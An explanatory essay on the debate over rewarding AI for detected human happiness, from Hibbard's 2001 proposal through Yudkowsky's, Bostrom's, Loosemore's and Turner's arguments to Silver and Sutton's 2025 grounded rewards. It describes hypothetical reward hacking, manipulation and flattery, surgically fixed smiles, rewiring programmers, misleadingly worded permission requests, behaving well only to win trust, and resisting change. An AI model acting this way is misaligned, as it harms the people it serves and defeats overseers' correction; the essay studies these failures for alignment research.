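# Rewarding machines for human smiles, and when this rewards manipulation

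## What was the proposal to reward machines for human happiness?

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that engineers could use human happiness as the reward for machines far more intelligent than people, to make those machines safe. The machines would watch faces, listen to voices and read body language, and learn to do whatever left people looking and sounding happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in 2006 that such a machine might produce the signs of happiness without making people happy.

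The two men were arguing about superintelligence, but more ordinary systems have the same set-up. A social media feed that ranks posts by clicks and a chatbot trained on users' ratings both learn from how people respond to them. An *expressed reaction* is any response an observer can record, such as a smile, a laugh, a tone of voice, a click or a rating. The *underlying state* is what the observer takes the reaction to show, such as happiness or satisfaction. The two usually occur together, and the dispute is about what happens when a machine has a reason to produce one without the other.

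### Rewards, classifiers and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a way for a machine to learn from the consequences of its actions. An agent (a program, a robot, an animal) takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and after enough games it will play well without anyone telling it which moves to make.

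*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) divides such a learner into four parts: the values it should raise or lower, an algorithm for learning behaviour, a model of the world, and a discount rate. The model helps the learner work out which action led to a reward, since the reward often arrives long afterwards, with many other actions in between. The discount rate sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards. If it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. With 0.99, it counts for about 90%. When the reward is somebody's happiness, the discount rate helps determine whether the machine learns to cheer people up this afternoon or to leave them better off next year.

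In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, and he counted evolution by natural selection as an example of it. His proposal addresses the motives by specifying the reward. He left the learning algorithm to whoever eventually found one good enough.

But rewarding happiness requires a way to detect it, and no instrument measures happiness directly. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns to sort things into categories from examples that people have labelled. In a 2006 email exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky used a toy training set of three pictures of smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, and it can then classify pictures that nobody has labelled. Since people never supply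 a definition of a smile, the program learns some rule that fits the examples, and more than one rule will fit.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters, as schools use exam marks in place of learning. When a classifier labels someone as looking happy, the label is a proxy for the person's expression, which is itself a proxy for their happiness.

### The 2001 article

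The three-page article appeared in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical whose readers were mostly interested in visualization. Hibbard noted the change of subject, called the piece a "column" and said it summarised a draft book. Ray Kurzweil had just told a graphics conference to expect intelligent machines in about 30 years, but Hibbard thought about 100 years was more likely. Yudkowsky later singled out the article for criticism because he took it for a peer-reviewed journal article.

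Hibbard thought these machines would differ from people in their social reach. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine running on the servers of the internet could know billions and talk to them all at once. A year later, in the 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he warned that such knowledge would give machines the power to "manipulate society in ways humans can never understand". He called this the real threat, and his remedy was to choose the right reward.

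The best-known alternative was the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his robots in a 1942 story: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself, with each law yielding to the ones before it. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and somebody has to apply them. He did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In the 2002 paper he argued that the safeguard is lost if the machines judge their own cases, and that the complexity of the cases will overwhelm people if they judge instead. He thought expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, fail in the same way because the world is too complicated for any fixed set of rules. He argued that minds learn judgement by reinforcement according to some set of values, so the values are what we should design. In people we call these values emotions, and the emotion he wanted in machines was love, meaning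 that they "should want us to be happy and prosper".

Ambiguity is a better argument against laws than for rewarding machines for human happiness. Happiness has borderline cases too, and whoever labels the examples has to settle them, so some of the ambiguity moves from the wording of a law to the training set. Hibbard granted that happiness is ambiguous, especially when people's interests conflict, but he expected the machines to learn to cope by simulating human society in detail.

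Hibbard proposed building the machines in two stages. Engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. He named no algorithm for this, but today the result would be called a trained classifier, in this case a *happiness detector*. Engineers then hard-wire the detector into a much more intelligent machine as the source of its reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Because the detector is hard-wired, the second machine learns how to act but does not change how happiness is recognised. Hibbard compared this built-in reward to people's inborn feelings about food and warmth. He also expected it to make the machines good students, since they would want to please their human teachers, and he asked that the teachers be sane and well-meaning.

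Hibbard proposed going by people's expressions rather than a list of things that are good for them because, as he wrote in 2002, democracy trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests, and a machine should do the same. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) added that one could try to write a complex formula for well-being, but that letting each person express it best respects human freedom. The most attractive thing about the proposal is that no company or committee decides what is good for you. The proposal therefore depends heavily on your expressions being your own.

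The article included several safeguards that critics sometimes unfairly leave out when they describe the idea as "reward smiles". The machine would learn to forecast human happiness, much as investors use learning machines to forecast prices, and the forecasts would feed into its reward. A trick that made people laugh today but left them miserable next year would then score badly, provided that the forecast was right. The machine would also forecast measures of the quality of life such as health and wealth. These do not depend on facial expressions, so smiles alone would not improve them, though Hibbard did not say how much weight they should have relative to the happiness detector.

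Hibbard also warned against reducing the reward to a single number such as average happiness. Suppose three people score 9, 8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 6. If the third person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8.5, so a machine rewarded for raising the average would be rewarded for the death. His model was instead a loving mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. In 2001 he gave no formula for turning this image into a reward.

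Love also includes wanting to be with the person one loves, and Hibbard saw a risk that a machine that wanted our company might force it on us. He suggested rewarding the machine when *we* want to be with *it*, so that it would only "try to attract our company". This change rules out coercion, but the machine would get the same reward whether people sought it out because it was good company or because it had made them dependent on it.

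The last safeguard was that the machines should have no values in their own interest. He later made an exception for interests derived from the goal of making people happy, which he thought safe because they stay subordinate to human interests. For example, a machine might learn to improve its own forecasts because better forecasts help it make people happy.

Hibbard expected corporations to prefer machines that maximise profit, and armies to prefer machines that win wars. He therefore wanted regulation requiring every intelligent machine to love all humans, modelled on safety rules for cars and household chemicals. His 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which has nearly the same title as the article, extended the demand in a chapter called "Super-Intelligent Humans Must Love All Humans". In the article, he had already suggested that human minds moving into machine brains should accept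 the same hard-wired love as a condition of the move.

### Relearning what happiness looks like

A hard-wired detector of human happiness cannot adapt if people change after it is trained. Hibbard's 2004 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* proposed replacing it with two learning processes that run side by side. The first learns to recognise who is human and who is happy, and its reward is "agreement from the currently recognized set of humans". The second learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first process currently recognises it. If people begin to show contentment in a new way, they will correct the first process, and the second will then work towards the updated target. Hibbard thought this safer in a changing world, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence".

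Agreement is also an expressed reaction, which creates a difficulty. The second process acts on the same people whose agreement trains the first, and nothing in Hibbard's design stops it from changing what they agree to.

The 2004 paper also put some engineering behind the image of the mother. The reward should weight unhappiness much more heavily than happiness. It should give heavy weight to the long term, to avoid "degenerate behaviors for immediate human pleasure". And it may go on counting people after they die, at the unhappiest possible value. In the example above, the average then falls from 6 to about 5.7 when the third person dies, and the motive for the killing has gone. (For somebody already at 0 the death would cost the machine only the chance of an improvement.)

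In 2005 Hibbard redefined happiness as long-term life satisfaction and borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls the principle that the machine should try to help the least happy people first. These rules combine badly if the reward tracks only the least happy person and the dead count as maximally unhappy. The first death then reduces the reward to its minimum, and nothing the machine does for anyone else can raise it. Hibbard noticed a similar problem in 2005 with people whom nothing could console. He wrote that it should be avoided but gave no method, and hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console everyone. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) settled on a formula that favours the unhappy but still counts everybody.

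Hibbard received Yudkowsky's criticism in June 2006, in a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 article. On 5 June he first replied that he had moved beyond the hard-wired detector and that Yudkowsky should criticise the newer design. In a second message two days later (2006), he explicitly repudiated the statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. He still held that "collective long-term human happiness should be the basic reinforcement value".

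Hibbard gave up the fixed detector because people change, which was not Yudkowsky's reason. He did not concede that a machine might pursue the signs of happiness instead of happiness itself, and he was still unsure that a fixed detector must lead to disaster. He imagined that people might be happier if they could take on other physical forms and still count as human, and that a superintelligence might recognize this and rebuild its own detector to suit. If that was the hope, he reasoned, the relearning should be designed in from the start. Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the old design and the new one.

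Hibbard also set out what he would accept as a fair test of his idea. The machine should recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how to do so. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy and give unhappiness more weight. It should combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no incentive to change the number of people, "such as by averaging". Hibbard had warned against averaging in 2001, but keeping the dead in the calculation removed the fault he had found in it. Finally, the machine should have models of every person, of what makes each of them happy in the long run, and of how people affect one another, which are much the same models it would need to manipulate them.

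On 15 June he wrote that he would intervene if anyone set out to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that. By 2012 he had turned to a different mathematical approach, based on utility functions. In the 2014 book he wrote that the original proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness".

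## Why might such a machine produce smiles instead of happiness?

Yudkowsky had two separate reasons for expecting Hibbard's machine to go wrong, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. First, the happiness detector might count things as smiles that no person would. Second, even if the detector identified every smile correctly, the machine might cause smiles in ways that make nobody happy. Improving the detector addresses the first problem but doesn't stop the machine from getting real smiles by bad means.

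In May 2003, three years before the argument over his book chapter, Yudkowsky gave both reasons in one sentence of a mailing list message, which Hibbard answered the next day. He wrote that a reward for happy faces, voices and body language would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug, and also by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The drug would make real people smile, so even a perfect smile detector would count them. The mannequins would count only if the detector mistook them for people.

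### If the detector has learned the wrong thing

Hibbard had read a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In the published version (2008), Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such a detector would cover the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. His reasoning has four steps.

1. People teach the detector what a smile is by labelling examples.
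2. Many different rules agree with all of the labels, and training settles on one of them.
3. Those rules give different answers about things that the examples left out.
4. A powerful machine can build things that nobody thought of including, and it will build whatever earns the most reward for the least effort.

If the detector has learned a rule that counts tiny smiley faces as smiles, the machine can produce smiles more easily by making those faces than by getting people to smile, because people take decades to raise and are often in a bad mood.

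In his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counted the possible rules for sorting images into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and 2 to the power of *that* number of rules. In a smaller example, an image of four pixels can take 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, rules. If somebody labels ten of the 16 images, the other six are still open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the labels perfectly. For each of those six images, 32 of the 64 rules classify it as a smile and 32 do not. You therefore can't infer anything about the remaining images from the labels unless you already prefer some rules to others. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Every learning program has one, and it may differ from yours.

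In Yudkowsky's example, the machine trains on three pictures of smiles, labelled "plus", and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled "minus". It then becomes a superintelligence and encounters eleven new things, including two molecular smiley faces. At least two ways of sorting these new things fit the training data. The sortings below are Yudkowsky's, and the rules in the headings are one way of arriving at them.

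| New item | "A smiling person" | "An upturned mouth under two eyes" |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth smile | plus | plus |
| Two molecular smiley faces | minus | plus |
| Frowns, cats, galaxies, nanofactories | minus | minus |

The version in the 2006 emails used dogs instead of the frowns used here. Without frowning people among the minus examples, "a human face" would also have fitted the labels, and the machine could have earned its reward from a planet full of miserable people. Well-chosen examples can therefore rule out some wrong concepts, and Hibbard's engineers would presumably use more than eleven. But Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that even a million examples give no assurance if none of them is a tiny smiley face. The simplest boundary around all the positive examples might still include some tiny face that the machine could build.

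Engineers who have read Yudkowsky can add tiny smiley faces to the negative examples, but they can only add cases they think of, and new technology creates cases that nobody could have labelled in advance. Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over her life support. A machine could not have learned from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending that support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece ever had to decide such a thing.

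He illustrated the general danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers want a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each, and test it on the rest, all of which it classifies correctly. The Pentagon then tries it on other photographs, where it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

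Yudkowsky said that the story "might or might not be fact", and he had looked for a first-hand report without finding one. The story is therefore worthless as evidence, but the statistical point does not depend on it. Researchers normally keep back some photographs for testing, to catch a network that has merely memorised its examples. In the story, this failed because the test photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the others. Good test results carry over only to cases from the same source as the test, and a machine that starts in a laboratory and ends up building things out of molecules will face cases very different from those it was tested on.

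Hibbard thought the comparison was unfair because he had never proposed a network like the army's. He wrote that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. His most quoted objection is that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is a different task from classifying them the way somebody wants. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of a forest by checking whether the pixels match, but the pixels don't show which photograph should count as a "plus". If the army had wanted a weather detector and the network had learned to find tanks, the researchers would have found it just as stupid, for the opposite reason. Similarly, somebody sorting paintings by expression would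 count the *Mona Lisa* as smiling, while somebody looking for happy people would leave her out because she is only paint. In his answer to Hibbard of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky added that people tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own goals. The superintelligence would be able to tell a molecular smiley from a person, but it would have no reason to care about the difference if its detector counts the smiley anyway.

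Hibbard's charge also fits poorly with his own 2001 design, in which a simple detector supplies the reward for a far more intelligent machine. A machine can combine a clever planner with a crude detector without contradiction, and this design practically guarantees that combination. His better reply was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector more accurate than any person. That is plausible for human faces, but it gives less reason to trust the detector on objects nobody has tested it on.

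On 15 June Hibbard made a stronger argument, about the distinction between telling things apart and classifying them. He said that people agree about most classifications, since otherwise they would not know what other people mean. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications, will learn to classify as they do wherever they agree, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. Yudkowsky had said that the information about how people want the new pictures sorted is not in the pictures and has to come from somewhere else, and human agreement is a sensible source for it.

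In Hibbard's 2004 design, people's agreement keeps retraining the detector. But the machine then has to recognise agreement, and Yudkowsky thought this merely moved the problem. Instead of molecular smiley faces, the machine might produce molecular loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined it mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

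Yudkowsky was too quick to treat the two designs as equivalent. If living people keep correcting the detector, they can object to the first loudspeaker, and the second would then earn the machine no reward. He argued that the corrections would come too late. A young machine cannot make tiny faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they do not count. Once it is a superintelligence, the sheer number of faces outweighs its makers' "frantic frowns". This argument holds if the machine becomes powerful suddenly. If its abilities grow over years, the first strange objects should appear while people can still do something about them, and relearning would help much more than Yudkowsky allowed.

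### If the detector is right about every smile

Yudkowsky granted, for the sake of argument, that Hibbard was right about all of this and that engineers could build a detector that counts every human smile and nothing else, but he said the machine would still fail.

The machine's reward depends on the number of human smiles. Pleasing people causes smiles, but so do drugs, surgery and electrodes. A capable enough machine can use any of these, and some produce many more smiles for the same effort than pleasing people does. The machine is an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure, so it will use whichever method produces the most smiles, even if that method doesn't make people happy.

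Suppose a contented person smiles for 40 minutes a day. A face surgically fixed in a smile would smile for all 1,440 minutes and earn the machine 36 times as much reward. If the machine can only tell jokes, it will work hard to tell good ones. If it also has surgical instruments and nobody to stop it, it will fix people's faces in smiles instead. Its behaviour changes sharply, even though its goal is the same and its detector has made no mistakes.

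Yudkowsky writes that the superintelligence would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. The gore has probably hurt the argument somewhat, because readers can easily dismiss the reasoning along with the picture. The euphoria drug example from 2003 makes the same point without the gore.

Hibbard's safeguards include forecasts of future happiness, but these don't help if they only predict what the detector will report, because a fixed smile would still be detected a year later. His separate forecasts of health and wealth would help a little, because removing someone's face would harm their health, but a safe drug with no side effects would pass both checks.

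Hibbard gave a different answer in 2003. He wrote that intelligence means having a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of one's behaviour, not a reflex that satisfies immediate values. An intelligent machine's model would connect human happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He used himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivates him, but his model of the world never leads him to consider giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

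The trouble is that Hibbard cares about his wife, and her voice tells him how she is. A recording would be worthless to him because it would tell him nothing about her. For a machine whose reward is the sound, the recording is as good as the wife, or better, since it never has a bad day. A richer model of the world would teach the machine what makes people happy, and it would also teach it what makes them *sound* happy. Where the two come apart, the reward follows the sound. (Hibbard also pointed out that babies start with simple likings for warmth and milk and grow to love their mothers. That is a suggestion about what training does to a mind, which is a separate matter from what the reward favours.)

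This failure is dangerous because the engineers might get no warning. As long as the machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, they will see a machine that pleases people. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an early period in which the machine makes people smile and every experiment seems to confirm the method. The Pentagon could return the tank detector, but a superintelligence might resist being changed, and Yudkowsky thought in his 2008 chapter that it would probably succeed.

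The weak machine in this story may behave well without hiding anything, because the harmful options are out of its reach. In that case, engineers could offer it those options in a simulation and see whether it takes them. Yudkowsky also raised a worse possibility in his 2003 message, that the machine would behave for as long as it calculated that it could not beat us in a fight. A commenter under his 2008 post took this further. If a machine simply adds up smiles, the few it can get from its programmers are trivial next to the number it could make later, so its overwhelming motive for behaving well would be to win their trust. Such a machine would also behave well in a simulation if it recognised that it was in one.

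The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the problem famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which programmers keep revising a machine's goal. The first goal is "make us smile". John Danaher noted in his summary of the book for the IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, that this suggests jokes to a person. The machine might instead paralyse everybody's facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make us happy instead, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. It might even do without the brains and play a digital recording of a blissful minute repeatedly.

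When the goal is a smile, the machine exploits the gap between an expressed reaction and the underlying state. Unlike the previous repair, changing the goal to happiness removes that gap, and if happiness is pleasure, the electrodes deliver it. The result is still wrong because people want more from life than pleasure, or mean more than pleasure when they talk about happiness. Bostrom's series therefore moves from an objection to rewarding smiles to an objection to a crude theory of happiness. Only the first objection counts against Hibbard's detector. The second is a reason to define happiness carefully, as Hibbard tried to do in 2005 when he settled on long-term life satisfaction.

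The online reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* (2014) summarize Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but its goal would be to make them smile, not to do what they meant. One reader of the notes objected to the idea of a mind that pushes a single number as high as it can. He wrote that people do not work like that, citing the economist Herbert Simon, who held that we look for an option that is good enough and then move on to the next problem. A machine that stopped at a modest number of smiles would do less damage. But the limit would not restrict its methods, and if drugging a few people is the easiest way to reach that number, the machine may still drug them.

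### Would it not ask first?

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that all such scenarios are incoherent. Besides the smiley faces, it discusses a machine imagined by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). This machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars because that is easier than building a world they would enjoy. Loosemore wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, so it is odd to call a machine that suggests it superintelligent.

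Loosemore's most practical point is that engineers could add code that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and liked the idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so most easily by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to check before it acts would rewire anybody without checking first.

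He is right about the order of events. Yudkowsky's example is a problem for the goal "Make the programmers as satisfied as possible", because rewiring people is one way to reach it. The example doesn't apply to the restriction "Do nothing until the programmers have agreed", because rewiring people without their agreement would break it.

Even under this restriction, the machine has an interest in the answer and chooses how to phrase the question. It might ask permission to offer "a treatment after which patients smile all day", a true description that a busy programmer might approve. Someone would have to specify what counts as a fair description and as free agreement, which Loosemore did not do. Hibbard's 2001 design also contains no checking code, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in his chapter. Loosemore's argument is a good reason to add some, but it is not evidence that the machine would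 be safe without it.

Loosemore also argued, more ambitiously, that any intelligent machine will know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it often has to cut its reasoning short. So if its programmers protest that the dopamine drip is a terrible mistake, it should suspect its own reasoning. If it ignores them, it is treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. He expected even a badly designed machine to notice this contradiction and rebuild itself to be safer.

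The machine in the story may still have reasoned correctly. If its goal is to maximise pleasure and the drip does that, the programmers made the mistake when they chose the goal. Their protest is excellent evidence of what they had meant, but the machine can infer this correctly and still carry on, unless its goal refers in some way to what they meant.

Loosemore was more persuasive about design. He argued that the frightening scenarios all assume a machine that is built from explicit logical statements, has goals written in the same form, and tries to maximise a measure of utility. He preferred systems in which a great many weak constraints push on one another until they settle, which is how he thought human minds work. He observed that nobody had ever built a logical machine with general intelligence, while there were about seven billion human minds. Today's neural networks look a lot more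 like his design than the one he attacked, and he deserves some credit for that. But the argument about smiles requires only a machine trained to increase a single number, and engineers still train neural networks that way.

When Loosemore posted the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter replied that the scenarios were only illustrations, and that anybody can guard against one particular disaster but there are too many to list beforehand. This is a reasonable defence of the general worry, but it also makes the worry hard to refute, because each time someone rules out a disaster, a defender can propose another.

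### What today's models change

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made fun of the idea of getting a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. The comparison is much less convincing now, because in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo included a network, trained on expert games and self-play, that could play the harder game of Go at a strong amateur level without looking ahead.

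Some of the pessimism about machines learning human concepts now looks mistaken too. A current AI model shown a microscope image of a smiley face etched in silicon can easily tell that it is not a happy person. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and pictures, while Yudkowsky's machine had only eleven examples, and its inductive bias is close to ours in ordinary cases. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus looks much better now than it did in 2006.

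The argument about the faulty detector is right on one point, that a strong optimiser brings about unusual cases. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one object in a million. Someone who tests it on a few thousand photographs will probably never see it fail. A machine that can search a billion designs for the highest score has about a thousand failures to choose from. Researchers have often fooled accurate image classifiers by searching for small changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice.

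Better understanding doesn't answer the argument that assumes a perfect detector. If a model's reward counts smiles, knowing exactly how a contented person differs from a paralysed face only helps it find more ways to cause smiles.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people disagreed about which of these arguments Yudkowsky had been making. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discussed whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should now think the problem easier than they once had, given that GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits pretty well. Barnett said he was not accusing them of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values. He claimed that they had expected it to be very hard to get a usable specification of those values before machines became dangerous, and that GPT-4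 made it look easier.

Yudkowsky's own writing supports both readings. In 2008 he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", where Friendly AI is his name for AI that is safe and good for people. He meant that no training data we can give a young machine will fully mark out a category such as "good". The success of current models counts against this claim, because it is about learning a concept. In 2015 he appealed instead to David Hume's observation that facts about how the world *is* do not settle how it *ought* to be. A machine could have an accurate picture of the world and be excellent at planning, and still need something further before it preferred good outcomes. Since this argument is about what a machine acts on, evidence that the machine understands more does not refute it.

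The two claims are easier to reconcile if we ask when the machine comes to understand happiness. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to know what people mean by the word. But in Hibbard's 2001 design, engineers build the detector first and fix it in place, so nothing the machine learns later can change its reward. Current models reverse this order, because they grasp the ordinary concept of happiness while people can still retrain them. This improves on the situation either man had in mind, and it gives engineers an option Hibbard lacked. Instead of counting smiles, they can ask a model whether somebody's life is going well and reward a machine according to the answer. But a machine that searches hard enough for favourable answers is likely to find the cases in which the model is wrong.

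## Would a machine rewarded for smiles come to pursue smiles?

Yudkowsky's argument about the perfect detector assumes that the machine will try to get smiles, or the reward that comes with them. A capable machine will fix people's faces in a smile only if it has one of these goals. Engineers choose the reward, but they do not directly choose what the trained machine will try to do, which depends on how training has changed it.

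### What a reward does to the learner

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the machine never sees its reward. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. After it acts, a separate training program receives the reward and adjusts the weights by a rule such as this:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes the action more likely)

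Suppose a robot tells a joke one time in ten when it sees a face, and its reward has averaged 0.2. One of the jokes gets a smile, worth 1. The middle term, the reward minus its average, is then 0.8, so the program makes joking near faces a little more likely. When the robot stays silent and gets nothing, the term is −0.2, and silence becomes a little less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the robot jokes whenever it meets anyone. It can learn to do this without having any idea of a smile or wanting one.

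Training could leave the robot with a set of habits, a goal of making people smile, or a goal of getting reward. As long as jokes are the only way to get smiles, all three produce the same behaviour, so the engineers can't tell which one the robot has. The three lead to different behaviour when the situation changes.

| What the training left behind | The robot gets the means to fix faces in a smile | The robot learns that frowns now earn the reward |
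|---|---|---|
| Habits, such as joking near people | It goes on joking | It goes on joking until retrained |
| A goal of making people smile | It fixes the faces | It goes on causing smiles |
| A goal of getting reward | It fixes the faces if the detector counts them | It makes people frown |

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people kept assuming, without giving a reason, that a machine trained with reward would aim to get reward. He summed up his view as "reward is not the optimization target" and limited the claim to training by rules like the one above.

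Turner argued that training can select machines that get a lot of reward without making them want it, just as evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes without producing people who try to pass on as many genes as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets its reward at the only red object in the building, training favours looking for red things as much as looking for reward.

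### A button for every smile

Turner applied this to smiles in a thought experiment. A person trains a huge neural network that controls an agent in the real world. She watches through a webcam, which the agent does not know about at first, and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes her smile. She gives it steadily harder tasks until it is generally intelligent. What does the agent do then?

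Turner considered two stock answers. In one, the agent kills the person and presses the button itself forever, which he thought possible but improbable. In the other, it paralyses her face into a smile. He called this "highly speculative" because it assumes that training has produced a single powerful goal, and that the goal happens to match how a human observer would describe the set-up. He expected training to produce a collection of habits instead, each tied to a kind of situation, such as telling a joke when somebody is near.

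He still thought something would probably go wrong, though he could not say exactly what. He was also 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent to care only about the quantities people usually discuss, such as reward or the number of happy people. A trained agent might also care about, for example, how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

Turner's argument works best against extreme failures such as the surgery. Reinforcement strengthens only what the machine has actually done, and a machine that has never operated on a face has no habit of doing so to strengthen. To operate for the first time, it would have to work out that surgery produces smiles and act for that reason. But a machine that talks to people will sooner or later flatter someone by chance, and if flattery gets more smiles than honesty, training will strengthen it just as it strengthens jokes. A machine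 can therefore learn to manipulate people without having the goal of making them smile.

### Would the habits add up to a goal?

Commenters on the thought experiment doubted that training would settle on a large collection of separate habits. One argued that training is more likely to find a behaviour that uses only a few of the network's weights, because the remaining weights can take almost any value and so a great many settings of the network produce that behaviour. Separate rules for every situation use many weights, while a general problem-solver with a few simple goals needs fewer. The commenter claimed only that the goal would be something fairly simple that had correlated almost perfectly with the reward during training, not necessarily smiles.

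Another commenter agreed, but only for machines trained on a very wide range of tasks. An agent trained only on smiles would gain little from a general problem-solver, so Turner's habits seemed more likely in that case.

Turner replied that a machine that searched for the best route to one fixed goal in every situation would be hopeless outside tiny mazes, because it would keep running out of time and re-solving problems whose solutions it could have remembered. He added that people, our one example of general intelligence, don't work like that. The first commenter then dropped the word "search" and described a problem-solver that works toward whatever goal the rest of the machine supplies, using plenty of remembered shortcuts. Turner said this was roughly what he had in mind too. By then they disagreed mainly about whether the machine has the same few goals everywhere or different ones in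 different situations, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

If a machine is slow to give up a method that has worked for a long time, a new method that earns 1.1 times as much reward may never displace the old one, but one that earns ten times as much probably will. In the earlier example, the fixed face earned 36 times as much as ordinary contentment, so slowness to switch would not protect anybody once the machine had discovered the fixed face.

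A commenter on *When is reward ever the optimization target* argued that Turner's thesis fails even for the simple kind of training, because a network trained on many tasks can acquire a learning procedure of its own, which is called meta-learning. The network could then use that procedure to learn what earns the reward in each new task and pursue it.

Hibbard could also better explain why he would never drug his wife to make her sound happy by distinguishing what trains a mind from what the mind pursues. The sound of her voice may have shaped what he cares about, but he came to care about her rather than the sound. Hibbard expected the simple values of any truly intelligent AI to grow richer in the same way, as a baby's do.

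Hibbard's own definition of intelligence, as planning with a model of the world, weakens his argument here. If a machine plans this way and scores each predicted future by what its happiness detector would report, it pursues those reports by design, whatever habits it might otherwise have formed. Turner made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for maximum reward. A baby is also born with social instincts as well as a liking for milk, while Hibbard's machine would have only the detector.

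### The argument returns in 2025

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton made a proposal that has a lot in common with Hibbard's. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They objected that language models learn largely from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They wanted "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. A cooking assistant would learn from whether the user found the cake tasty, and a medical one from how much the user's head still hurts.

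One measurement is rarely enough, so Silver and Sutton's reward has two levels. At the lower level, the agent tries to raise some combination of measurements. If the user asks to get fitter, the combination might include heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. At the upper level, the system adjusts the combination according to how satisfied the user is. If the user is sleeping well but feels miserable, the system changes what it rewards. Silver and Sutton suggested that this could let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of learning.

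Silver explained the safety advantage on a DeepMind podcast, using the old example of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He said that a system whose overall goal is human well-being, and that understands people's "distress signals and their happiness signals", would notice that the paperclips were upsetting people and change its behavior. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

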